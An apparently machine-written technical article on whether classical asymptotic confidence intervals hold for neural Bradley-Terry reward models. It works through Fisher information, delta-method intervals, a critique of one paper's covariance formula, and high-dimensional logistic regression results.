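# Do classical asymptotic guarantees hold for neural reward models with billions of parameters?

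## What a reward model estimates and what classical theory promises

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a person or another AI model preferred. They then use it mainly to improve other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and they keep the one with the highest reward.

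A reward model's score is normally reported without an error bar, although it is estimated from a finite sample of noisy judgements. The standard way to compute one in classical statistics is to fit the model by maximum likelihood, measure how precisely the data determine the parameters, and use that precision to set the width of an interval around the estimate. The theory behind these intervals assumes that the model is correct and that the sample keeps growing while the number of parameters stays fixed. Reward models have billions of parameters and often far fewer comparisons, so how much of the classical guarantee applies to them is an open question.

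### From comparisons to a score

Rewards and labels usually meet in the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

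Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time.

Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. The parameters that minimise the average loss also make the observed labels most probable, so they are the maximum likelihood estimate.

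Developers replace the language model layer that predicts the next word with a reward head, which outputs a number. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on judging whether answers are culturally appropriate, gives the usual formula, $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ holds the network's internal features at the last token (a word or piece of a word), $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if developers freeze the features and train only the head, the task becomes logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. Developers often train every layer beneath the head as well, as in *CRISP*.

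Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Adding 5 to every reward, or any amount that depends only on the prompt, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The constant $b$ therefore cancels, and no number of comparisons can determine it. A reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. An interval for "the reward of one answer" must measure that reward relative to something, such as a fixed reference answer to the same prompt.

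### The theorem and its interval

Take the reward head on frozen features, and write $\Delta h$ for the difference between the feature vectors of two compared answers. If $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins, the comparison carries Fisher information

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta h\,\Delta h^\top .$$

Fisher information measures how sharply the data determine the parameters. A comparison contributes most when the two answers have very different features and the outcome is uncertain. A comparison with $p = 0.95$ contributes about a fifth as much as one with $p = 0.5$ and the same feature difference $\Delta h$.

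Let $I$ be the average information per comparison, $n$ the number of comparisons, $w^*$ the true weights and $\hat w$ the maximum likelihood estimate. The classical theorem has two parts. The estimate is consistent, meaning that $\hat w$ converges to $w^*$ as $n$ grows. Its error is also approximately normal, with a variance that the information matrix fixes:

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat w - w^*) \;\to\; N(0,\, I^{-1}).$$

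Users rarely care about the weights themselves. The delta method carries the result over to any smooth function $g$ of the weights by treating $g$ as a straight line near the estimate, which gives $g(\hat w)$ a variance of about $\nabla g^\top I^{-1} \nabla g / n$. For the reward of an answer relative to a reference, $\nabla g$ is simply the feature difference between them, so the standard error is

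$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\Delta h^\top I^{-1} \Delta h / n}.$$

The Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus this standard error times a normal quantile, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The 95% is the interval's coverage, meaning that if researchers drew many datasets of the same size and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The theorem guarantees this coverage only in the limit of large $n$.

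Suppose the reward depends on one feature, the number of worked examples in an answer. In each of 400 comparisons, one answer has exactly one more worked example than the other, and annotators prefer the one with more 280 times. The estimated weight solves $\sigma(\hat w) = 280/400 = 0.7$, so $\hat w = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$. Each comparison contributes $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ to the information, for a total of 84. The standard error is therefore $1/\sqrt{84} = 0.109$, and the 95% interval for the weight runs from 0.63 to 1.06.

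For an answer with three worked examples and a reference with none, the estimated reward difference is $3 \times 0.847 = 2.54$, with a standard error of $3 \times 0.109 = 0.327$ and an interval of 1.90 to 3.18. The answer should therefore beat the reference between 87% and 96% of the time. But nobody compared answers that differed by three examples. The interval accounts for sampling error in the weight, but it is based on the assumption that the third example adds as much reward as the first.

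### What each condition does in the proof

CMU's *Lecture Notes 15*, from a graduate statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, prove the theorem for one parameter in a few lines. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the logarithm of the probability of the data under parameter $\theta$. At the maximum $\hat\theta$ its slope is zero, and a Taylor expansion around the true value $\theta^*$ turns that fact into

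$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*) = \frac{\ell'(\theta^*)/\sqrt{n}}{-\ell''(\tilde\theta)/n},$$

with $\tilde\theta$ somewhere between the two. The numerator is a scaled sum of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, so the central limit theorem makes it normal with variance $I$. The denominator is an average, and the law of large numbers takes it to $I$. A normal variable with variance $I$, divided by $I$, has variance $1/I$. Six conditions hold this argument up.

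- Independent data. Both limit theorems need comparisons that do not influence one another, and the way developers build large datasets strains this. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe collecting comparisons in rounds. They looked for new pairs that resembled the current reward model's mistakes, and language models labelled them with human-labelled pairs as a guide. At a later stage they kept, without relabelling, pairs on which the reward model was already confident. Both the choice of a comparison and its label then depend on earlier ones.

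- A fixed number of parameters. The law of large numbers settles an information matrix of fixed size. If the matrix grows with the data, even consistency can fail: in an example from CMU, a machine measures the blood sugar of $n$ patients twice each, every patient adds an unknown mean, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the machine's error variance tends to half the true value.

- A correct model. Some value $\theta^*$ must actually generate the labels. The numerator then has mean zero at $\theta^*$, and its variance equals the curvature in the denominator. Li and Misiakiewicz (2018), in *Lecture 3*, notes from a Stanford course, first derive a longer variance formula that keeps slope and curvature apart, and then use the correct model to collapse it to $I^{-1}$. Under a wrong model the estimate converges to the best available fit instead, and the short formula generally gives the wrong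 width.

- Identifiability. If two parameter values give the same probabilities for every comparison, the estimate has no single point to converge to. The constant $b$ in the reward head breaks this condition, and leaving it out repairs the damage.

- An invertible information matrix. The last step divides by $I$, and a handout from Imperial College London accordingly requires $I$ to be positive definite. An identifiable model can still fail here. Suppose the reward were $w^3$ times a feature: every $w$ would give different probabilities, yet at $w = 0$ the reward does not react to small changes in $w$, and the information is zero. Networks with every weight in training have many such flat directions.

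- An optimizer that reaches the maximum. The proof starts from a slope of zero. For a linear head the log-likelihood has no false peaks, but a finite maximum need not exist. Fang and colleagues note that the estimated strength of an object that wins every comparison runs off to infinity. In the worked example with 10 comparisons instead of 400, this would happen in about 3% of datasets.

In full networks, the problem with the optimizer is more ordinary: developers stop training early. *CRISP* stops after two passes through the data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made a single pass through about 15 million comparisons, and at around 12.6 million the training loss of its 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped while the gradients spiked. Stopping at 12 million would have produced a noticeably different model, and the theorem does not describe the sampling error of a model stopped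 at such a point.

The Carnegie Mellon list also includes a smooth likelihood and a true parameter value away from the edge of the parameter space. A linear head with unrestricted weights meets both conditions.

### Five targets

Liu, Shi and Sun observe that uncertainty in RLHF may concern a reward parameter, a win probability, a ranking or the value of a policy. The literature does not always distinguish between these. Five targets matter for a reward model, and the worked example includes a version of each.

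The theorem applies directly to the weight. In the example, the weight means the reward for one more worked example. In a real reward head, it is one of several thousand coefficients on features that nobody chose or named, and its interval is of little use except for computing other intervals.

Users of a reward model normally want the difference between two rewards, and the interval for that difference must account for the estimated weights the rewards share. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, computes a separate interval for each answer. It bounds the preference probability by comparing the low end of one interval with the high end of the other, and it counts a prediction as confident only when the intervals do not overlap. For answers with three and two worked examples, measured against a reference with none, the intervals are 1.90 to 3.18 and 1.27 to 2.12.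 These overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident, and the implied range for the difference is −0.22 to 1.92. Applying the delta method directly to the difference gives 0.63 to 1.06, which is a fifth as wide and excludes zero. Using separate intervals is conservative here because the two estimates rise and fall together.

More data would shrink both kinds of interval towards zero width, but it would not reduce the randomness in the next label. Even with $w$ known exactly, an answer with one more worked example loses 30% of its comparisons if the true probability is 0.7. An interval of 65% to 74% for that probability does not predict which answer the next annotator will choose.

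Average accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the trained reward model scores the preferred answer higher. If the example's model ordered 280 of 400 new, independent pairs correctly, its estimated accuracy would be 70%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. The calculation would be the same for a network with a trillion weights, but the result applies only to pairs like those in the test.

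The true quality of a selected answer is the hardest of the five to estimate. Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good answers, and each estimated reward has an independent normal error. A 95% interval for any one answer misses its true reward 5% of the time, but the interval for the highest-scoring answer misses about a third of the time ($1 - 0.975^{16} = 0.33$), because that answer has the largest positive error.

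High accuracy does not guarantee that a reward model will work well for selecting answers or training a model, either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that as scores on RewardBench, a common accuracy test, rise from about 80 to over 90, results on other benchmarks, including harder best-of-N tests, do not consistently improve. However, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) cites a correlation above 0.9 between accuracy on one image-and-text benchmark and results after best-of-N selection, for models that judge in writing. A correlation across models helps in choosing between them, but it does not quantify the uncertainty in the quality of the answer that one of them selects. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that its evaluator agrees with reader votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but it applies that figure only to the original stories, not to text that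 a model writes after training against the evaluator.

### The size of current reward models

Classical theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the sample grows, so the dimension ratio $p/n$, the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of comparisons, goes to zero. How far practice is from this limit depends on what one counts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives sizes for several widely used models, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 and WorldPM papers give their own. For the reward head alone, the table assumes 4,096 features for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 8,192 for those with 70 billion or more. These are the dimensions that Liu, Shi and Sun list for LLaMA models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

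| Reward model | Parameters | Comparisons | $p/n$, every weight | $p/n$, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 8 billion | about 80,000 | 100,000 | 0.05 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 70 billion | about 80,000 | 875,000 | 0.10 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | over 2.4 million | 2,900 | 0.002 |
| WorldPM, largest | 72 billion | about 15 million | 4,800 | 0.0005 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, largest | 8 billion | 26 million | 300 | 0.0002 |

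Even the largest dataset has hundreds of parameters per comparison if every weight is counted. If only the head is counted, the ratio of parameters to comparisons is small in every row, though 0.05 or 0.10 is not obviously small enough. The biggest datasets also depend heavily on AI labels or forum votes. Datasets labeled by dedicated human annotators are smaller. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) offers just over 40,000 comparisons, and using that number would double the head-only ratio in the first two rows.

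Some reward models do not fit the table because they write out a judgement in words and so have no single scoring layer. NVIDIA built one on a 550-billion-parameter model for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and trained a new variant of it for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the choice with studies in which such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. That advantage is in dispute, since Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter scalar model beats the written-judgement models on their benchmarks. NVIDIA trains its written-judgement models by reinforcement learning, so the result is not a maximum likelihood estimate and the theorem cannot supply error bars for it.

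At the other extreme, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* keeps a 32-billion-parameter network fixed and trains only a head of a few thousand parameters on top. This takes about a thousandth of the compute needed to train the whole network, and the resulting reward model beats GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 6.6 points on a benchmark for image-and-text answers. This kind of head comes closest to the setting of the classical theorem.

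## Confidence intervals for a reward head trained on frozen features

A reward head on frozen features is the natural test case for the classical theorem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, built a theory of RLHF on this case. They modeled the reward as a weighted sum of $d$ known features, taken from a pretrained model without its last layer, and proved that the error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Their bound contains an unspecified constant, so it cannot give a 95% interval. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derived the limiting normal distribution of the estimated reward. Their paper is the clearest attempt so far to give a language-model reward a classical confidence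 interval.

### Why freeze the network

Freezing the features makes the information matrix small enough to invert. OPT-1.3b, the language model that Liu, Lu and Sun use, has 1.3 billion parameters, so an information matrix for all of them would have about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ entries. The model's last layer produces 2,048 features, so the matrix for a head on those features has 4.2 million entries, and a laptop can invert it in seconds. If the annotators are equally reliable, fitting the head is an ordinary logistic regression.

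Freezing the features also has a statistical advantage. The pretrained features do not depend on the comparisons, so the only randomness left to account for is in which pairs people saw and how they labelled them. If developers tuned the features on the same comparisons, a new dataset would produce different features, and the formula for the head alone would miss that source of error. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) adds the practical argument that training on stored features takes less compute, is more stable and is easier to reproduce.

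Freezing the features can reduce accuracy only slightly. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that linear heads on frozen features pick the preferred answer 75–80% of the time on the Nectar dataset and 58–62% on HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree only about 63% of the time. Accuracy usually differs by less than 3 points between features from models with and without preference training. On HH-RLHF, *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% accuracy for a linear reward model and 62% for a fully trained GPT-2. GPT-2 is a small, old network, so this is weak evidence about large ones. The 66% result also suggests that accuracy on HH-RLHF can exceed the 60–62% cap that the first paper attributes to annotator disagreement.

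But the theorem requires the true reward to be exactly linear in the chosen features, which is a stronger condition than good accuracy, and it is not obvious which features to choose. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* finds that the layer supplying the features affects which signals the head picks up, and that heads with similar benchmark scores can have different specialisations. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), changes to the protocol, including which end of a long conversation to cut off, raised a linear head's accuracy from 56.5% to about 61%. Each choice of features defines a different linear model, and these models cannot all contain the true reward. Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that they fix the features to simplify the theory, and that InstructGPT, the OpenAI system they use as their example, can train them further.

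### A model with unequal annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun extend the Bradley-Terry model to annotators who differ in reliability. Let $u$ describe an annotator's background, such as age, education and experience with language models. The probability that this annotator prefers the first answer is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(c(u)\, w^\top \Delta h\big), \qquad c(u) = \psi_0(u) + \gamma^\top \psi(u).$$

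Here $c(u)$ is the annotator's reliability, $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions of the background, and $\gamma$ is a list of unknown coefficients. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, an annotator with reliability 1 prefers it 73% of the time, as in the ordinary model. An annotator with reliability 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and one with reliability 0 prefers it 50% of the time. An annotator with reliability −1 prefers the worse answer 73% of the time. The term $\psi_0$ has no coefficient to estimate, so it fixes the scale. Without it, doubling $w$ and halving $\gamma$ would leave every probability unchanged.

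Because $w$ and $\gamma$ multiply each other, the problem is no longer a single logistic regression, and the likelihood can have false peaks. With either one held fixed, though, estimating the other is a well-behaved problem. The algorithm therefore alternates. In each round it takes one gradient step for $w$ and then one for $\gamma$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta_1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, c(u_i)\, \Delta h_i, \qquad \gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \frac{\eta_2}{n}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,(w^\top \Delta h_i)\, \psi(u_i).$$

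The label $y_i$ is 1 if the first answer won and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the model's current probability that the first answer wins, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are step sizes. The algorithm box in the paper omits $\psi_0$ from the reliability, but the gradients in the supplement include it. Theorem 1 bounds the squared error after $T$ rounds by the sum of what remains of the initial error, which shrinks geometrically with $T$, and sampling error, which shrinks like $1/n$.

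### From the theorem to the interval

Theorem 2 states that if the number of rounds grows fast enough relative to $\log n$, the estimates of $w$ and $\gamma$ jointly have the classical normal limit, so the algorithm does as well as exact maximum likelihood estimation.

Theorem 3 carries this over to the reward of one answer with features $h$:

$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(\hat w^\top h - w^{*\top} h\big) \to N\big(0,\; h^\top \tilde I^{-1} h\big), \qquad \tilde I = I_{ww} - I_{w\gamma} I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1} I_{\gamma w}.$$

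The subscripts mark blocks of the information matrix: $I_{ww}$ for the reward weights, $I_{\gamma\gamma}$ for the reliability coefficients and $I_{w\gamma}$ for the overlap between them. The subtracted term is the information lost because the annotators' reliability is unknown. For example, if there is one weight and one reliability coefficient, with $I_{ww} = 0.20$, $I_{\gamma\gamma} = 0.09$ and $I_{w\gamma} = 0.06$, the information left for the weight is $0.20 - 0.06^2/0.09 = 0.16$. The weight's standard error is then 12% larger than if the reliability were known.

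Theorem 4 allows the user to replace $\tilde I^{-1}$ with an estimate $S^2$ from the data. The 95% interval for the reward is then

$$\hat w^\top h \pm 1.96 \sqrt{h^\top S^2 h / n}.$$

These results assume that the numbers of reward features and background features stay fixed as $n$ grows, and that the features are known and bounded. They also assume that the true reward is linear in the reward features and that true reliability is linear in the background features. They treat the comparisons as independent draws from one population and assume that the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. Finally, they assume that the algorithm starts near the true parameters and that the overlap between $w$ and $\gamma$ is weak.

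The supplement shows that the last two conditions are demanding. The starting point must be closer to the truth as features are added, and the limit on the overlap contains a constant that grows exponentially with the square root of the product of the two dimensions. For 2,048 reward features and 38 background features, with every bound in the assumptions set to 1, that constant is above $10^{242}$. The overlap must be smaller than an eigenvalue divided by six times this constant, so in practice it must be zero. The proof therefore does not cover an application of that size, although the algorithm may well converge anyway, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

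### The simulation and the application

Liu, Lu and Sun test the intervals on simulated data and then apply the method to real comparisons, a setting that has little in common with the simulations.

| | Simulation | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Reward features | 3 | 2,048 |
| Comparisons used for fitting | 200, 400 or 600 | about 33,800 |
| Comparisons per reward weight | 67 to 200 | about 17 |
| Source of the labels | the assumed model | 1,500 people |
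| Coverage of 95% reward intervals | 91.7% to 95.3% | not measured |

In the simulation, prompts, answers and annotators are random numbers, and the three features are products of them. The reliability function gives half of the simulated annotators negative reliability, so the estimation problem is not trivial. With 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals for the rewards of four answers have coverage between 94.9% and 95.3%. With 400 comparisons coverage is about 92%, and with 200 it ranges from 91.7% to 94.3%. If these figures come from 2,000 simulated datasets, as the paper's figures for the weights do, chance would explain a deviation of about half a point, so the shortfall of about three points at 400 is real. The classical interval works here, but it needs several hundred comparisons even with three features and a correct model.

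The application uses data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored the answers. Liu, Lu and Sun kept the first turn of each conversation, turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, and used 80% of them for training. They took the features from OPT-1.3b. Nobody knows the true rewards of these answers, so coverage could not be measured directly, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is 95%, including the much smaller number of comparisons per weight, which can by itself make classical intervals too narrow.

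The comparisons are also not independent. There are about five per conversation, and if a participant scored answer A above B and B above C, then A must also beat C. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs changes the variance of the estimate, which is then no longer the inverse of the information. If each participant ranks $K$ equally good answers, so that every order is equally likely, the true variance is $(K+1)/3$ times what the formula for independent pairs gives. With four answers the factor is 5/3, and a nominal 95% interval covers the truth only 87% of the time. This calculation ignores any correlation between conversations with the same participant.

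The theorem describes an optimizer that takes each step on the whole dataset and continues until the error from the starting point is negligible. The application instead used 20 passes in batches of 32, or about 21,000 steps, with a step size of 0.00005. These settings were chosen using the test set. With plain gradient steps of this size, the estimate would cover only about 10% of the distance to the maximum in a direction where the curvature of the loss is 0.1. An adaptive optimizer could get much further, but settings chosen for good predictions do not guarantee convergence.

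The intervals for the reliability coefficients also look too narrow. The coefficient for never-married annotators is 0.130, with an interval of 0.126 to 0.134. A comparison between answers whose rewards differ by $\Delta r$ contributes at most $(\Delta r)^2/4$ to the information about such a coefficient. An interval this narrow would require typical reward differences above 4, even if every annotator in the dataset had never married. In the paper's two printed examples, the differences are 0.02 and 1.55. Those answers come from a different set of prompts, so the training pairs may have had larger differences. Still, the claim that these small effects are statistically significant needs checking.

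Researchers could partially test coverage with little compute. They could keep the 2,048 real features, treat the fitted weights as the truth, generate new labels from the model, refit, and count how often the intervals contain the known rewards. This would detect errors caused by the number of features or the optimizer, but not those caused by a nonlinear reward or dependent labels.

### Two answers, one set of weights

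Liu, Lu and Sun use the fitted model to compare two language models, zephyr-7b-beta and dolly-v2-7b, on 805 prompts. For each prompt they compute an interval for the difference between the two answers' rewards. An interval entirely above zero counts as a win for zephyr, one entirely below zero counts as a loss, and the rest are ties, worth half a win each.

The paper gives two examples. For a request to review a science fiction film, zephyr's answer scores 0.494 and dolly's 0.472. The interval for the difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183, which includes zero, so the comparison is a tie. For an annotator with reliability 1, the chance of preferring zephyr's answer could be anywhere from 24% to 77%. A tie in estimated reward does not mean that the answers are equally good, since dolly's review mistakenly says that Will Smith plays James Cameron, the film's producer. For a Bloody Mary recipe,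 the scores are 1.445 and −0.101, and zephyr wins because the interval, 0.384 to 2.708, is entirely above zero. Over all prompts, zephyr's win rate is 50.373%, so it has six more wins than losses. The paper presents this comparison as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on the two models.

The result depends on how wide the intervals are, and the formula for their width contains a mistake. Write $V$ for the variance matrix of $\sqrt{n}\,\hat w$, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the features of the two answers. The estimated difference is $\hat w^\top(h_1 - h_2)$, so the delta method gives

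$$\text{Var} = \frac{(h_1-h_2)^\top V (h_1-h_2)}{n} = \frac{h_1^\top V h_1 + h_2^\top V h_2 - 2\,h_1^\top V h_2}{n}.$$

Liu, Lu and Sun keep the first two terms and drop the third, the covariance. They argue that the answers are independent given the prompt because they come from different language models. But the answers are already written when the user computes the interval. The uncertainty is in $\hat w$, which both scores use. If the weight on a feature is too high, it raises the scores of all answers that have that feature.

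For the earlier pair of answers with three and two worked examples, the correct interval for the difference was 0.63 to 1.06. Treating the two scores as independent widens it to 0.08 to 1.62. The paper's upper bound for dependent answers adds the two standard errors, which is safe but gives an even wider interval, the same range as comparing the ends of two separate intervals.

With more than one feature, the error can go in either direction. Suppose a reward depends on tone, scored from −2 (curt) to 2 (warm), and on the number of sources cited. The two estimated weights have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1. Answer A is warm and cites one source, so its features are (2, 1). Answer B is equally warm but cites none (2, 0), and answer C is curt and cites one (−2, 1).

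| Comparison | Correct standard error | Without the covariance | Coverage of the resulting 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.30 | almost 100% |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.32 | 88% |
| A and C, tone scored from 3 to 7 | 0.40 | 0.77 | almost 100% |

A and B are similar, so most of the error in their scores is shared and should cancel when we take the difference. If the estimated weight on sources is 0.25, the correct interval for the difference is 0.05 to 0.45. Without the covariance, the interval is −0.34 to 0.84, which includes zero, so a clear difference looks like a tie. A and C have opposite tones, so an error in the weight on tone moves their scores in opposite directions, and leaving out the covariance makes the interval too narrow. The only change in the last row is that 5 has been added to every tone score. This changes neither the difference between the answers nor any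 predicted preference, but it more than doubles the standard error computed without the covariance. The zero point of the tone scale is arbitrary, so a formula whose result depends on it cannot be right in general.

Statisticians who rank players or teams know this problem. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a guide to a software package, fits scores to seven baseball teams with Baltimore's score fixed at zero. Baltimore's standard error is therefore 0, and the other teams' are about 0.34. Treating Detroit's and Milwaukee's scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.49 for the difference between them. The guide instead recommends quasi standard errors, which are adjusted so that users can combine them as if the scores were independent, and which give about 0.35 for this difference.

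Zhu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two answers to a prompt have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the data contain only comparisons between them. The first feature is the same for both answers, so the data provide no information about its weight. This makes the uncertainty about either answer's reward unlimited, although the uncertainty about the difference between the rewards is still finite. They propose subtracting a reference vector from all features, such as the most common feature vector in the data.

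Something similar may have happened in the comparison of zephyr and dolly. The two printed intervals extend 1.161 and 1.162 on either side of the estimate, almost the same width for a film review and a cocktail recipe. One explanation is that a component common to all answers dominates the uncertainty of every single score. That component would cancel in a correct calculation, which would shrink the intervals and could turn many ties into wins or losses. A simple correction is to use the feature difference $h_1 - h_2$ instead of $h$ in the interval formula. This would not fix the dependence between comparisons or the small number of comparisons per weight, both of which make the intervals too narrow. The printed intervals may therefore be too wide or too narrow overall, and only measuring their coverage could show which.

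## When the number of features is not small beside the number of comparisons

Liu, Lu and Sun fitted their reward head's 2,048 weights to about 33,845 comparisons, or about 17 per weight. That is more than the five or ten observations per parameter that a common rule of thumb requires for the classical formulas. But Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, showed that this rule is wrong and calculated how large the formulas' errors are. Their results are directly relevant to such reward heads because fitting one is a logistic regression.

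### A limit that keeps the ratio

Sur and Candès let the numbers of features and observations grow together and hold the ratio $\kappa = p/n$ constant, rather than letting it go to zero. This limit gives a better approximation for an existing dataset because it uses that dataset's ratio, even though nobody collects data this way.

They also hold constant the signal strength $R$, the standard deviation of the true reward difference across comparisons. Otherwise the labels would become perfectly predictable as the number of features grew. Most of their experiments use $R^2 = 5$, at which a perfect reward function would agree with 79% of the labels. At $R = 1$ it would agree with about two thirds. The basic version of the theory assumes that the features are independent normal variables.

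In this limit the maximum likelihood estimates are centred on the true weights multiplied by a common factor $\alpha > 1$, and they vary more than the Fisher information implies. The likelihood-ratio test, which compares the best fit with and without a given weight, fails too. If the weight is zero, classical theory says that twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Sur and Candès find that it follows that distribution scaled up by a factor greater than 1. Sur, Chen and Candès had already proved this in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) for the case where every weight is zero and $p/n$ is below one half.

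The inflation comes from overfitting. A head with many features can fit some of the noise in the labels, so the labels on the training pairs look more predictable than they are. A logistic model fits more predictable labels with larger weights.

### The experiment with 800 features

Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features, so $p/n = 0.2$. When they plotted the estimated weights against the true ones, the points lay around a line with slope 1.499 instead of 1. With that slope, the model would on average estimate a true reward difference of 2 as 3, and so predict a 95% chance of winning when the true chance is 88%.

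Sur and Candès then set half the weights to zero and refitted the model on 10,000 new datasets. The estimates of the zero weights had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while classical theory predicts 2.66 (in units where each feature has variance $1/n$). A 95% interval for a zero weight based on 2.66 would contain zero only 73% of the time. In practice, software reports a larger standard error because it computes the information at the inflated estimates, where outcomes look more certain and each observation appears to carry less information. For the weight they examined, the reported standard error was still always below 4.5.

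The likelihood-ratio test gave p-values below 5% for 10.77% of the weights whose true value was zero, about twice the correct share. The error was proportionally larger for very small p-values, with 0.136% falling below 0.01%, nearly 14 times the correct share. Someone searching thousands of weights for a few significant ones would find many false positives.

A reward head can easily reach this ratio: the head of a 70-billion-parameter model would do so if developers trained it on HelpSteer3-Preference alone.

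### Three equations in three unknowns

The size of these errors depends only on $\kappa$ and $R$, through a system of three equations. It is easiest to read if we follow a single comparison. Let $D$ be the true reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other answer. If we fit the head without this comparison, the fitted difference is

$$F_0 = \alpha D + \sqrt{\kappa}\, s\, Z,$$

where $Z$ is standard normal noise. Adding the comparison to the training data pulls the fitted difference up to the value $F$ that solves

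$$F = F_0 + \lambda\, \sigma(-F).$$

Here $\sigma(-F)$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the outcome that did not happen, so surprising comparisons pull harder. The unknowns $\alpha$, $s$ and $\lambda$ solve

$$s^2 = \frac{\lambda^2}{\kappa^2}\, E\big[\sigma(-F)^2\big], \qquad E\big[D\,\sigma(-F)\big] = 0, \qquad E\left[\frac{1}{1+\lambda\,\sigma'(F)}\right] = 1-\kappa.$$

The averages are over $Z$ and $D$. The distribution of $D$ is a normal distribution with variance $R^2$, reweighted by $2\sigma(D)$ because the better answer wins more often. This is the system of Sur and Candès, rewritten in terms of the preferred answer.

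The first equation shows that noise in the weights comes from the model's errors on its training data. The second holds because the slope of the log-likelihood is zero at the maximum, including in the direction of the true weights. The third sets the average leverage equal to $p/n$, where leverage is the degree to which a comparison determines its own fitted value.

The slope $\alpha$ is the factor by which the estimated weights are too large. The spread $s$ is the standard deviation of an estimated weight in the units of the experiment. The pull $\lambda$ is approximately the squared standard error that software reports for the reward difference in a typical new pair. The true variance of that difference is $\kappa s^2$, so software understates it by a factor of $\kappa s^2/\lambda$. The same factor is the multiplier in the likelihood-ratio test. For $\kappa = 0.1$ and $R^2 = 5$, Sur and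 Candès give $\alpha = 1.168$, $s = 3.347$ and $\lambda = 0.9605$, so the multiplier is 1.166.

### The error for a head with 2,048 features

The head in Liu, Lu and Sun's application has $p/n = 0.06$. Sur and Candès give solutions for ratios of 0.1 and 0.2, but not for this one. *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (Chen and Mazumdar, 2026) expands the equations for small ratios. Interpolating between these results for $R^2 = 5$ gives $\alpha \approx 1.09$, $s \approx 3.03$ and $\lambda \approx 0.50$. The table shows how often an ordinary 95% Wald interval would contain the true reward difference in a typical new pair, calculated from the solutions. The last column is for pairs whose true rewards differ by 4.5, or two standard deviations. For $p/n = 0.20$, $\lambda$ comes from the 10.77% figure.

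| $p/n$ | Slope $\alpha$ | Spread $s$ (classical value 2.66) | Coverage, equal rewards | Coverage, rewards 4.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.09 | 3.03 | 94% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 1.17 | 3.35 | 93% | 86% |
| 0.20 | 1.50 | 4.74 | 89% | 71% |

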